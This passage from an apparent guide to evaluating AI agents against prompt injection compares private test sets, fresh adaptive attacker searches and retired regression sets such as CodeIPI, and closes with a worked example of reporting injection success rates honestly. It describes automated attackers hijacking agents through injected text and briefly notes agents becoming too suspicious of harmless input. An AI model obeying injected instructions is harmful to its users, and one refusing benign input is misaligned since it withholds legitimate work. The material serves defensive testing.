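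Private sets, such as the 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs withheld from Anthropic, are cheaper once they exist and keep developers from tuning to the exact attacks. But somebody trustworthy has to hold them, and outsiders can't check them for duplicates or judging mistakes. Each time a developer receives a score, changes the agent and asks for a new score, it also learns a little about the hidden attacks, so after ten rounds of fixes the set is no longer really held out.

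A fresh search of equal effort on each target is the only one of these methods that looks for the new agent's own weaknesses. It also takes the most work, because testers must repeat it for every agent and every major update, and a sound comparison needs several independent searches per target. The score depends heavily on the attacker. If testers improve their attacker between two releases, they have to run the improved version on the older agent too, or the newer agent will look worse just because the attacker is better. If the attacker is too strong, it succeeds against nearly every agent and the test can't distinguish them, just as fixed sets can't when nearly every attack fails. For example, the longer-trained Shade attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against both Fable 5 and Opus 5.

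Retired sets are still useful as regression tests, which check for the return of old faults and take few resources to run. A failure on such a test deserves immediate attention. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a public test for coding agents, would suit this purpose. It has 35 cases with an injection and 10 without, and its documentation gives the version and the date of the last update, and states that the agent's instructions included a defense. The harmless cases show whether an agent has become too suspicious. A pass is hardly worth publishing, though, because a perfect score on 35 injections leaves an upper limit of 8% on the attack success rate, even if all of them are independent, and any developer can train on a public set.

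Most developers could sensibly run a retired set of attacks on every update, use a private set to compare releases, and run a fresh search for attacks before telling customers that an agent can safely read untrusted text. If they can't afford the fresh search, dropping the safety claim is better than basing it on one of the cheaper tests.

### One result stated in two ways

Suppose testers run 600 saved injections on two invented agents, Q and R. Six succeed against Q and 30 against R. A press release might put it like this:

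> Agent Q blocked 99% of real-world attacks, making it five times safer than agent R.

The arithmetic is correct. But the attacks came from a test set and not from the real world, the successes may be concentrated in a few scenarios, and nobody has said how either agent does against an attacker who adapts. A sound statement of the same result takes longer:

> In May 2026 we ran 600 injections, ten for each of 60 scenarios, once each on agents Q and R. Testers had found these injections between January and March on two older models from other companies, keeping each one after a single success. When rerun on the model they came from, 62% worked again. By our count, they use about 25 techniques. Neither Q's developer nor R's had seen them. Six injections succeeded against Q, in 3 scenarios (5% of scenarios, 95% interval 1–14%), and 30 succeeded against R, in 12 scenarios (20%, interval 11–32%).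 Two people reread all 1,200 transcripts and changed no verdicts. We then gave one automated attacker 50 tries per scenario against each agent. It hijacked Q in 27 of the 60 scenarios and R in 33, a difference that could be due to chance. Q resists the older attacks better than R does, but neither agent is safe against an attacker who adapts.
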